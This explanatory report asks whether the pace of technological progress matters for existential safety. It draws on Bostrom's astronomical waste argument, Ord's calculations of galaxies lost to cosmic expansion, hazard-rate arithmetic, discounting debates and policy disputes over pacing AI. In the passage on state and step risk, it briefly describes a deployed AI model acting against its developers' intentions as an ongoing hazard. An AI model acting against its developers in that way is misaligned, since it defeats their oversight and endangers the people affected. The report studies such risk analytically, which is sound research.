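# Does the speed of technological progress matter for safety when the future is cosmically long?

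## What does it mean to ask whether speed matters?

People have long argued over whether humanity should slow technological progress for the sake of its survival. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of how progress affects the risk of extinction, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) trace the case for slowing down at least as far back as the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. They see it again in the 2023 calls to pause artificial intelligence (AI) development. The possible length of humanity's future makes the question harder than it first looks.

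Suppose humanity could develop powerful technologies, such as cures for ageing, ships that carry settlers to other stars and AI far beyond human ability, by 2060, or by 2110 if it went more carefully. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly one billion years, and that descendants who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could last at least a thousand times as long again. Fifty years is one twenty-millionth of a billion years (own arithmetic), so the delay would seem worthwhile if it made the technologies safer. But many people alive today who might have lived to see 2060 would be dead by 2110. The world would also spend another half-century with its nuclear arsenals, and people might not use the time for safety work.

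### Three questions in one

Disputes about speed often run three questions together:

- Does delay waste value, because good things that could have existed sooner do not exist in the meantime?
- Does the speed of progress change the chance that a catastrophe ends or ruins the human future?
- If humanity survives, does the speed at which it got there change how good the future is?

A graph in Ord's chapter helps to distinguish them. The horizontal axis is time, and the height of the curve is the value humanity achieves at each moment. For a classical utilitarian, that height would be all the happiness in the world at that time minus all the suffering. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the average height multiplied by the duration.

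A delay keeps the curve near its present height for longer and shifts everything after that to the right. If the end date doesn't change, a fifty-year delay gives humanity fifty more years like the present and fifty fewer years of whatever it would have become. A catastrophe ends the curve or drops it close to zero permanently. A change in the quality of the future raises or lowers the curve, perhaps until it ends.

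Ord's graph relies on the assumptions that value can be roughly added up and assigned to dates, and that a year of happiness in the distant future counts as much as a year of happiness now. Someone who rejects either assumption can still ask the three questions but cannot answer them by comparing areas on the graph. The graph also leaves out rights, and rules that nobody may break whatever the benefit.

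The length of the future affects each question differently. A long future makes a delay small as a share of the total, although a small share of an enormous total may still be a large amount. It raises the stakes for catastrophe and for quality, because a curve that humanity cuts short or lowers today would otherwise have continued for all that time. Pointing out that the stars will burn for billions of years therefore addresses the worry about waste, but it doesn't help determine whether going faster makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

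The quality of the surviving future gets the least attention of the three. Ord raises the possibility that humanity's values become fixed at some stage, in which case better values at that moment could guide people for millions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends setting up institutions and policies now to prevent an extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power. A society that went through that transition quickly might not have time to set them up. A poor future and a catastrophe differ partly in degree, because a permanent tyranny that destroyed most of what humanity could have achieved would count as a catastrophe even if everyone survived its beginning.

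### How risk adds up over time

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however terrible they are.

To work out how speed affects that chance, we need a way to add up risk over time. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI, gives an example. With a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the hazard over a year adds up to 0.12, but the probability of a catastrophe within the year is about 11%, because each month's hazard counts only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

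Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as X, and the probability of lasting survival, S, follows from it:

S = exp(−X)

Here exp(−X) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −X. If X covers only a limited period, the same formula gives the chance of surviving that period. When X is zero, survival is certain. As X grows, S falls towards zero but never reaches it.

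If the hazard rate were a constant 0.1% a year (an illustrative rate, not an estimate; own arithmetic), X over a century would be 0.001 × 100, or 0.1, and humanity's chance of survival would be about 90%. Over a thousand years, X would be 1 and the chance about 37%. Over ten thousand years, X would be 10 and the chance about 1 in 22,000. Over a million years, the chance would be practically zero. A million years is only a thousandth of the time the Earth will stay habitable.

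So a hazard rate that looks tolerable within one lifetime rules out a cosmically long future if it never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that lasting survival is possible only if X is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. If the hazard rate in the example halved every century, X would never exceed about 0.14, and the chance of surviving for good would be about 87% (own arithmetic). But the rate has to fall fast enough. If it halves only each time the elapsed time doubles, X is still infinite.

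Survival in their model means avoiding catastrophes that people cause. It leaves out asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats, for which they cite an estimate of less than one chance in 870,000 a year. Something natural would eventually end humanity, but the dangers that speed could plausibly affect in the coming centuries are mostly caused by people.

### State risk and transition risk

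How speed affects safety depends on where the risk comes from. State risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, such as a world with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, comes from taking a step, such as first deploying a new technology. Examples of transition risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for a January 2025 conference talk include work in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate.

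One technology can pose both state risk and step risk. Gan, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applies it to AI companies. Using a model of a given ability is a state, and each additional month gives the model another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step. If a company takes more months to make the same gains in ability, it increases the state risk without changing the step risk.

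The 0.1% example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the hazard rate applies only while humanity crosses a dangerous range of technology, and the crossing takes a century. The chance of survival is then about 90%. At half the speed, the crossing takes two centuries, X doubles to 0.2, and the chance of survival drops to about 82%. Now suppose the danger is a single step with a 10% chance of disaster. Humanity faces the same 10% whether it reaches that step after one century or two, unless it uses the extra time to make the step safer (own arithmetic).

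Most proposals to go slowly rest on that "unless", which is an assumption about what people do with time and does not follow from the definitions. The definitions also leave open whether taking a step faster makes it more dangerous. In Gan's model, the risk of a step depends on how far the technology moves, not how fast. In a different model, running two risky experiments at once could be more dangerous than running them in sequence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for that case.

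### What going faster means

"Faster" has at least two meanings in this literature. Acceleration means moving faster through technology levels, either temporarily (over a limited range) or permanently. Advancement means shifting the whole course of progress earlier by a fixed time. Ord illustrates advancement in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) with a short burst of faster progress that leaves science, the economy, culture and moral norms permanently a year ahead of where they would have been.

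A temporary acceleration normally produces an advancement. If progress ran at double speed for ten years and then returned to its usual pace, humanity would remain ten years ahead of schedule. If it ran at double speed permanently, the lead would keep growing, reaching ten years by the end of the first decade and a hundred by the end of the first century (own arithmetic). An argument about being one year ahead forever does not necessarily apply to a permanently higher rate of progress, so the difference matters when a paper gives a verdict on "speed".

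Both ideas, in their pure form, assume that all technologies move together, but real policies rarely work that way. A government can fund vaccine research, restrict a class of experiments or limit the computing power that goes into AI, and each changes the order in which capabilities arrive as well as the average pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that speeding up vaccine development while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in overall speed.

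### Whose interests count

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about delay because they disagree about who matters. On the impersonal view, possible future people count in full, whereas on the person-affecting view, only people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we choose count.

Hardly anyone not yet conceived will exist "anyway", that is, whatever we choose. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different people come into existence. In practice, the person-affecting view therefore comes close to a concern for people alive now.

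How bad extinction and delay are depends heavily on which of the two views we take. On the impersonal view, extinction means the loss of all the good lives that would have followed, possibly for billions of years. On the person-affecting view, the loss is the rest of the lives of the people then alive. That is a huge loss, but similar in scale to other human disasters, unless some of those people could have expected enormously longer or better lives. A fifty-year delay matters little on the impersonal view because it is a tiny fraction of the whole future, but for someone aged sixty it would very likely determine whether they receive a cure for ageing or die without it.

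### The main answers

Five positions recur in the literature:

- Delay costs so little in comparison with even a slight change in the chance of catastrophe that those who count all future people equally should put safety before speed, as Bostrom concluded in 2003.
- Whether it is good to advance all progress depends on how humanity ends, and in particular on whether arriving earlier also brings the end forward, according to Ord.
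- Faster progress can be safer, and in a later version of their study Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.
- People alive now cannot wait long, because they are dying in the meantime, so that even a considerable risk from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) may be worth accepting for their sake, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates.
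- Safety research and institutions need time to catch up, which is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing as head of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities.

Not all of these conflict. Bostrom's two papers point in nearly opposite directions, but he need not have changed his mind between them. In the earlier one, he deals mainly with the impersonal view and already says that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to care about speed. In the later one, he adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and leaves the impersonal view for future work. Ord objects that the usual argument for advancing progress ignores how humanity's history ends, but he does not say that progress is bad.

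The disagreement between Amodei and Trammell and Aschenbrenner is harder to explain away, since both sides are talking about the chance of catastrophe. But they have different changes in mind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central result concerns technological progress in general, while Amodei wants to slow one technology so that safety work can keep up with it. He also argues that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI, which is a reason concerning the quality of the future.

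Those who favour slowing down disagree about how much. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes legislation with speed limits but still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. The difference between one year and twenty is negligible on a cosmic scale, but it determines which policies a government would have to adopt and whether it could adopt them without its rivals' agreement.

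## How much is lost for each year that expansion into space is delayed?

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is the best-known argument that delay matters little, though it begins with reasons to think the loss is enormous. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. A civilisation that had spread to those stars could use the energy to support people with good lives, so Bostrom measures the loss from delay by the lives that could have been lived in the meantime.

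### Bostrom's count of lost lives

Bostrom confines his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He reasons as follows:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros).
2. A civilisation could use each star's energy to run computers that perform 10⁴² operations per second. All the stars together would allow 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating the person's surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time.
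4. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss per second is some 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He also gives an estimate without simulated people. If 10¹⁰ biological humans lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10¹³) fewer lives.

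The number of stars is the most certain of these inputs. The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from a 2002 manuscript on planet-sized computers and assumes molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. Estimates of the brain's processing power are rough, and a simulation that matched a brain step for step would count as a life only if it had experiences. The biological version avoids these problems, but its figure of ten billion people per star is an assumption. Bostrom also mentions an estimate by the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could make productive use of all the order now decaying in the supercluster.

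These estimates run from 10²³ to 10⁴⁶ lives per century, too wide a range to rely on any one of them. Bostrom says it matters only that they are huge. But most of the uncertainty cancels out if we measure the loss from a delay as a share of the total. If the supercluster could support its population for ten billion years, about the lifetime of a star like the Sun, that would be 100 million centuries. A one-century delay would then lose one part in 100 million, whether each century holds 10²³ lives or 10³⁸ (own arithmetic).

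### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Waiting also shrinks the region that humanity could ever settle, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out the consequences under the standard cosmological model, in which distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, but everything beyond them is receding.

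A map of how far away each galaxy is today shows why this creates a limit. A beam of light that leaves Earth now crosses one light year of the map in its first year. Once the distances between galaxies have doubled, it crosses only half a light year of the map per year, and after the next doubling only a quarter. The beam never stops, but its progress across the map adds up to a finite total, much as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Ord puts the total at 16.5 billion light years. The reachable universe, which he calls the affectable universe, is a sphere of that radius. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see.

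A mission that leaves a year later misses the first year of travel, so the radius of the region it can reach shrinks by one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times that of the radius, or about one part in 5 billion. On average, three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that the loss would reach 1% after 50 million years, about 20% after a billion and about 80% after ten billion. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach.

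Humanity first loses the galaxies that would have taken longest to reach. Travelling at or near the speed of light, settlers who left today could reach half the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. The three that become unreachable this year lie at the very edge of the reachable region, and settlers would have arrived there only in the extremely distant future, after many of today's stars had burnt out. Counting galaxies therefore probably overstates this part of the loss.

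### Fuel that burns in the meantime

A late start also means the settlers find the stars a little older wherever they go. Ord puts the combined light of all the stars in the reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Over a year, that is as much energy as converting seven million Suns entirely into light would release (own arithmetic).

The share of usable fuel lost each year depends on the technology. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year uses up one part in ten billion of its lifetime light. The smallest stars last for trillions of years and lose a much smaller share each year. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.068% of its mass over its whole life. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, according to Ord. If a civilisation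 could use that process, one year of a Sun-like star's light would be about one part in 850 billion of the energy obtainable from the star (own arithmetic).

The table shows both absolute and fractional losses. The galaxy figures for one year and one million years are Ord's, and the rest are this report's own calculations. The last column uses Bostrom's biological estimate for the Virgo Supercluster alone.

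| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable galaxies | Share of a Sun-like star's lifetime light | Biological lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 3 | 0.00000002% | 0.00000001% | 10²¹ |
| 100 years | about 300 | 0.000002% | 0.000001% | 10²³ |
| 10,000 years | about 30,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0001% | 10²⁵ |
| 1 million years | about 3 million | 0.02% | 0.01% | 10²⁷ |

The two kinds of loss thus add up to about three parts in 100 million for a century's delay, which also means 10²³ fewer lives. Ord thinks the proportion is the right measure for most purposes, because the benefits of a delay also grow with the size of the future. A year's wait would make up for its losses if it made the ships faster by one part in 5 billion, or if it brought an equally small improvement in what people achieve in each galaxy or in humanity's chance of surviving until the launch. Counting lives instead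 would mean including the lives gained from these benefits as well as those lost through delay.

### What if the cosmology is wrong?

These figures depend on the nature of dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives its accelerating expansion. A review of cosmic expansion in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the limit of our reach at a redshift of about 1.8, the same value Ord gave in 2021. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light, and it is higher for more distant galaxies. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, already lie beyond the limit.

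Both sources assume that dark energy keeps a constant density, which corresponds to w = −1, where w is dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density. Ord reports that measurements put w within about 10% of that value. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the reachable universe is still finite. If w is −1/3 or higher, the limit disappears, as Heyl also finds in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, and leaving late would put no galaxy permanently out of reach. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and time itself may end.

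Measurements of the universe's present expansion cannot settle its future. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008), a review of the field, notes that dark energy might fade away, or that the universe might stop expanding and collapse. If the universe were going to collapse or tear apart, humanity would face a deadline and would have to weigh any delay against the time left. But if the deadline were 20 billion years away, the loss from a year's delay would still be only a few parts in 20 billion (own arithmetic). A delay of decades would cause a large loss only if the end came far sooner than the observations give any reason to expect.

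### How quickly could humanity spread?

A century of slower technological progress delays expansion by a century only if humanity would otherwise have left as soon as it could. If preparations took millions of years anyway, or if nobody wanted to go, the century might make no difference. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that preparations could be short. They imagine probes that land on an asteroid or planet in another galaxy and build copies of themselves from local material. Launchers near the Sun would provide the initial push, so each probe would need to carry only the fuel for slowing down.

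The copying machine in their design weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They arrive at this weight by comparison with living things: an acorn of about one gram can build an oak tree that produces more acorns. With the fuel for braking, they arrive at three probes:

- a fission-powered probe of 35 tonnes that travels at 50% of the speed of light
- a fusion-powered probe of 15 tonnes that travels at 80%
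- an antimatter-powered probe of 5 kilograms that travels at 99%

They conclude that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to begin settling the entire reachable universe.

Humanity currently uses about 12 trillion watts, and at that rate it would take some 23 billion years to use as much energy as the six hours of sunlight needed for the launches (own arithmetic). The plan assumes a civilisation that can already capture most of a star's light. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe, as a reasonable upper limit on the machine's weight. A machine that heavy would multiply the launch energy by nearly 17 million, to roughly 11,000 years of sunlight (own arithmetic), which is still brief on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI to become available over "the next few millennia", so people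 could easily disagree about when a delay would begin to cause any loss.

Faster probes increase the absolute amount lost with each year of delay, because they could reach more. But Ord finds that the share lost each year is nearly the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Speed matters far more than the departure date. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that, with these designs, probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 36 times as much matter as probes travelling at 50% (own calculation from their totals). Part of this difference arises because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands. Ord assumes that ships stop along the way and accelerate again, which allows slower ships to get further.

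If humanity spent 100 million years developing the faster probe, it would lose only about 2% of the galaxies. It could also launch slow probes early and fast ones later.

### Rivals for the same galaxies

The estimates so far leave out other civilisations. Bostrom counted only one supercluster, partly because the further away a region is, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will reach it first. If others are also spreading through space, we would lose territory to them by starting late, in addition to what we lose to the expansion of space.

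In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how near such rivals are. They begin with the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Advanced life may have to pass through several "hard steps", evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely (own arithmetic). Since small stars can shine for trillions of years, most advanced life should appear in the distant future.

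Hanson and colleagues' solution is that civilisations like ours must appear before a deadline. What they call "grabby" civilisations expand at high speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. Anyone in an empty region must therefore have appeared before the grabby civilisations arrived. The model needs only three quantities. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the frequency of grabby civilisations by assuming that humanity's date is typical of when such civilisations begin. They infer that expansion is very fast because we see no alien regions in the sky, and slower neighbours would be visible long before they arrived.

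On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and could meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If humanity's share were similar, it would be well under 1% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, and we would not have settled most of the galaxies he counts as lost each year, even without delay.

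The remaining share would be more sensitive to delay. Suppose rivals approach from all sides at our speed and each civilisation keeps whatever it reaches first. A one-year delay then moves the eventual border inwards by half a year's travel. If humanity and its rivals would meet in 2 billion years, humanity loses about one part in 1.3 billion of its territory for each year it waits. If they would meet in 200 million years, it loses about one part in 130 million (own arithmetic). These losses are 4 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion in an empty universe. Even at the higher rate, a century's delay would lose humanity less than one part in a million of its territory.

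How much weight to give these numbers depends on whether humanity really appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small stars are mostly uninhabitable, humanity is not so early, and we don't need a deadline to explain its date. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, and they mention ocean worlds as a possible exception.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges a different assumption, that expansion would be visible. If machines can spread without giving off much that astronomers could detect, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding nearby. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that we have missed the signs and the aliens expand more slowly.

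Humanity could not safely wait to see a rival before starting to expand. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth when its first light reached us. The closer its speed was to that of light, the less warning we would have. On the impersonal view, galaxies full of flourishing aliens are not wasted, so whether losing territory to them would be bad, and how bad, depends on how good their lives would be compared with those of our descendants.

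### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Bostrom's calculation assumes that energy is worth as much now as later. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation interested in computation should save nearly all its energy for the distant future. They rely on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's waste heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Even an ideal computer makes occasional errors, and it has to erase bits to reuse the memory it corrects them with. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits the same energy can erase.

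The coldest surroundings available over large regions are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools as space expands and will reach a minimum of around 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as it is today. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now. The "aestivation hypothesis", named after animals that sleep through hot summers, is that we may see no aliens because they have gathered their resources and are waiting for the universe to cool.

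If this were right, a civilisation that ran Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people today would be wasting energy that could support vastly more of them later. It would benefit from waiting to use its resources, but a delay in acquiring them could still leave it with less, because it has to collect matter before it drifts out of reach or somebody else takes it.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument is wrong about the physics of waste heat. A computer doesn't have to dump its waste into the background radiation. It fundamentally uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of complete disorder, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

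They illustrate this with two bodies of matter, one hot and one cold. An engine running between them can power the erasures and move the resulting disorder into the colder body until both reach the same temperature. An ideal engine would get the maximum number of erasures from the pair without using the background radiation, so waiting for that radiation to cool would gain nothing. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold gas.

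Waiting would help only after a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every difference of this kind. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and keep it as a new reservoir while the radiation outside cooled. Building containers takes matter, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that the falling temperature gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless. On their account, the cooling doesn't make up for a late start. They add that their model, like the one they criticise, treats the background radiation as an unlimited store for waste heat, and that a more realistic treatment might invalidate both arguments.

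## Does the low cost of delay mean that safety comes before speed?

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who regrets the lives lost to delay should worry far more about a catastrophe, which would prevent the lives of every future century. He therefore rejects the idea that settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity, even though this seems to follow if each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives.

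### Bostrom's exchange rate

His argument rests on four premises:

1. The value of the future is the sum of the value of the lives in it, wherever and whenever people live them.
2. An advanced civilisation could support vast numbers of good lives for billions of years.
3. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, a minute share of that time.
4. People can change humanity's chance of getting there by more than that share.

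If we should also maximise expected value (the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), then safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed. Bostrom summarises the utilitarian's goal as "Minimize existential risk!"

To see how large the difference is, suppose the usable future lasts T years, all equally valuable, and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. After a delay of d years, the expected value, measured in years, is:

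E = p × (T − d)

Suppose the future lasts a billion years (T) and humanity is almost certain to survive (p close to 1). A delay of d years loses d billionths of the total, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds about a hundredth. The two balance at a delay of 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If humanity had only an even chance of survival, one percentage point would be worth a delay of nearly 20 million years, because waiting would lose less in expectation (own arithmetic).

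By the same calculation, a fifty-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in 20 million. Bostrom exaggerates slightly when he claims that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on the date, since a smaller reduction in risk would not make up for the delay. But anything that slowed the whole world's technology by decades would probably raise or lower the risk by much more than one in 20 million.

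Bostrom's argument doesn't determine whether faster or slower progress is safer. At the illustrative hazard rate of 0.1% a year, spending fifty more years in a dangerous condition would lower humanity's chance of survival by almost five percentage points. That loss is nearly a million times the loss from the fifty-year delay itself (own arithmetic). Putting safety first therefore means choosing whichever pace gives the best chance of survival, which could be a fast one.

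### Does value add up across people?

Bostrom thinks the argument needs only a weak version of its first premise, that some significant part of what matters adds up across people. This is compatible with the views of people who value relationships or character as well as happiness, and of those who value diversity and think that each extra person adds less of it.

Diminishing returns strengthen the case for safety over speed. Suppose the second half of a billion-year future added only a tenth as much value as the first half. Cutting fifty years off the end would then matter less than if both halves were equally valuable, while extinction would still lose everything. But diminishing returns weaken the claim that the far future matters more than poverty or disease today, because they make the whole future worth less.

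Someone who gives no weight to people who might never exist would reject the premise. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They accept that, on a person-affecting view, extinction may not be bad apart from what it does to those who die. But they point out that with some disasters involving superintelligence, there would be a large future population whether or not the disaster happened, and the disaster would determine how good those people's lives were. Most views about future people imply that it is better if those lives go well.

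Bostrom also assumes that future lives would be worth living, because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide the minimum conditions for a good life. But it might not do so. If future lives were bad on average, delay would lose nothing of value, and those lives would give us no reason to prevent extinction.

### What if the future counts for less?

In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) defines a discount rate as a guide to comparing future costs and benefits with current ones. Bostrom's calculation uses a rate of zero, which means the future counts as much as the present.

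At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit t years away counts for exp(−0.01t) as much as the same benefit now. However long the future lasts, it counts for no more than 100 undiscounted years. If nearly all the value lies in an advanced civilisation not yet built, reaching it a year later loses about 1% of that value. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies about one year of delay, and a fifty-year delay would lose 39% of the value. The table shows how quickly the delay justified by each percentage point falls as the discount rate rises, assuming a billion-year future and almost certain survival (own arithmetic).

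| Discount rate per year | Whole future, in years at full weight | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 10 million years |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 | 1 year |

Bostrom says his conclusion can accommodate some discounting, but it can't accommodate much. At discount rates above about 0.02% a year, cutting risk by one percentage point no longer makes up for a fifty-year delay.

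Discounting is normal in business, and Cowen defends that use of it in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018). A firm has good reason to value a payment due in 20 or 30 years at less than the same payment today, because money received today can earn interest. But Bostrom's argument concerns well-being, and counting someone's well-being for less merely because it comes later is what economists call pure time preference.

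One argument for pure time preference is that without it, the present generation would have to sacrifice too much for later generations. Another is that special ties give us stronger reasons to care about people who are closer to us in time. Mogensen explores this idea in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* and quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who called it the only ethical argument for a positive rate "that has some traction". Mogensen also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that special ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may spend more on her own child than on a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle her to poison the stranger's child.

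Cowen rejects pure time preference for decisions that affect a whole society. He says that at rates such as 5% or 7%, five cents today can count for more than saving the world hundreds of years from now. He also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged very little. He argues that it would be absurd to care less about their safety because their ship was faster. Wiblin, his interviewer, applies discounting backwards. At 1% a year, Tutankhamun's well-being would count for more than that of 100 trillion people today (own arithmetic).

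Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers favour a zero rate, but only 38% of economists with expertise in the subject agreed in a recent survey. They concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument, but they doubt that special ties could justify a rate high enough to do so.

### Can anyone lower the risk, and would the gain last?

The fourth premise is an empirical claim with little direct evidence. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At Bostrom's exchange rate, that chance is worth 10,000 years of delay (own arithmetic). Their estimate is a judgement, and they count such estimates among the weakest points in their case.

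They also work out how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer spending the money on mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000. One sufficiently pessimistic set of views is to expect only 10¹⁴ future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. They consider these views unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

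*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on a forum about how to do the most good, questions how long the gains from reducing extinction risk would last. Its author expects them to fade quickly, as the measurable benefits of health and development programmes do within years or decades. If the gains lasted only a thousand years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a ten-year delay (own arithmetic).

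The comparison with health programmes isn't very convincing, because a village that receives no help this year may catch up later, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction. If a safety measure prevents extinction, every later generation exists because of it. The benefit lasts until some other catastrophe ends it, which might happen soon.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that the higher we think existential risk is, the less astronomical the value of reducing it. Many people who regard safety as overwhelmingly important also believe the risk is very high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

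Thorstad begins with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries that humanity is certain to survive. At a risk of 0.1% per century, it would be worth 999 such centuries.

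Suppose we cut this century's risk from 20% to 19% and leave the risk in every later century at 20%. The expected future grows from 4 centuries to 4.05, a gain of five years (own arithmetic). Bostrom's 10 million years is two million times as much. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century's worth of value, because the risk would return to 20% in the next century.

More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. In Thorstad's model, if the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value does not grow but people could cut the risk by a tenth in all future centuries, the gain would be five-ninths of the present century's value.

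But a civilisation might grow far more abruptly. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a solar system full of conscious digital minds could hold 10²³ lives per century, compared with 10¹⁰ for an Earth like today's. Suppose humanity reached that level after ten centuries, each with a 20% risk. Its chance of getting there would be only about 11%, but cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would still be worth about 50 billion centuries of life at the present scale (own arithmetic). So high risk alone doesn't make safety work only modestly valuable.

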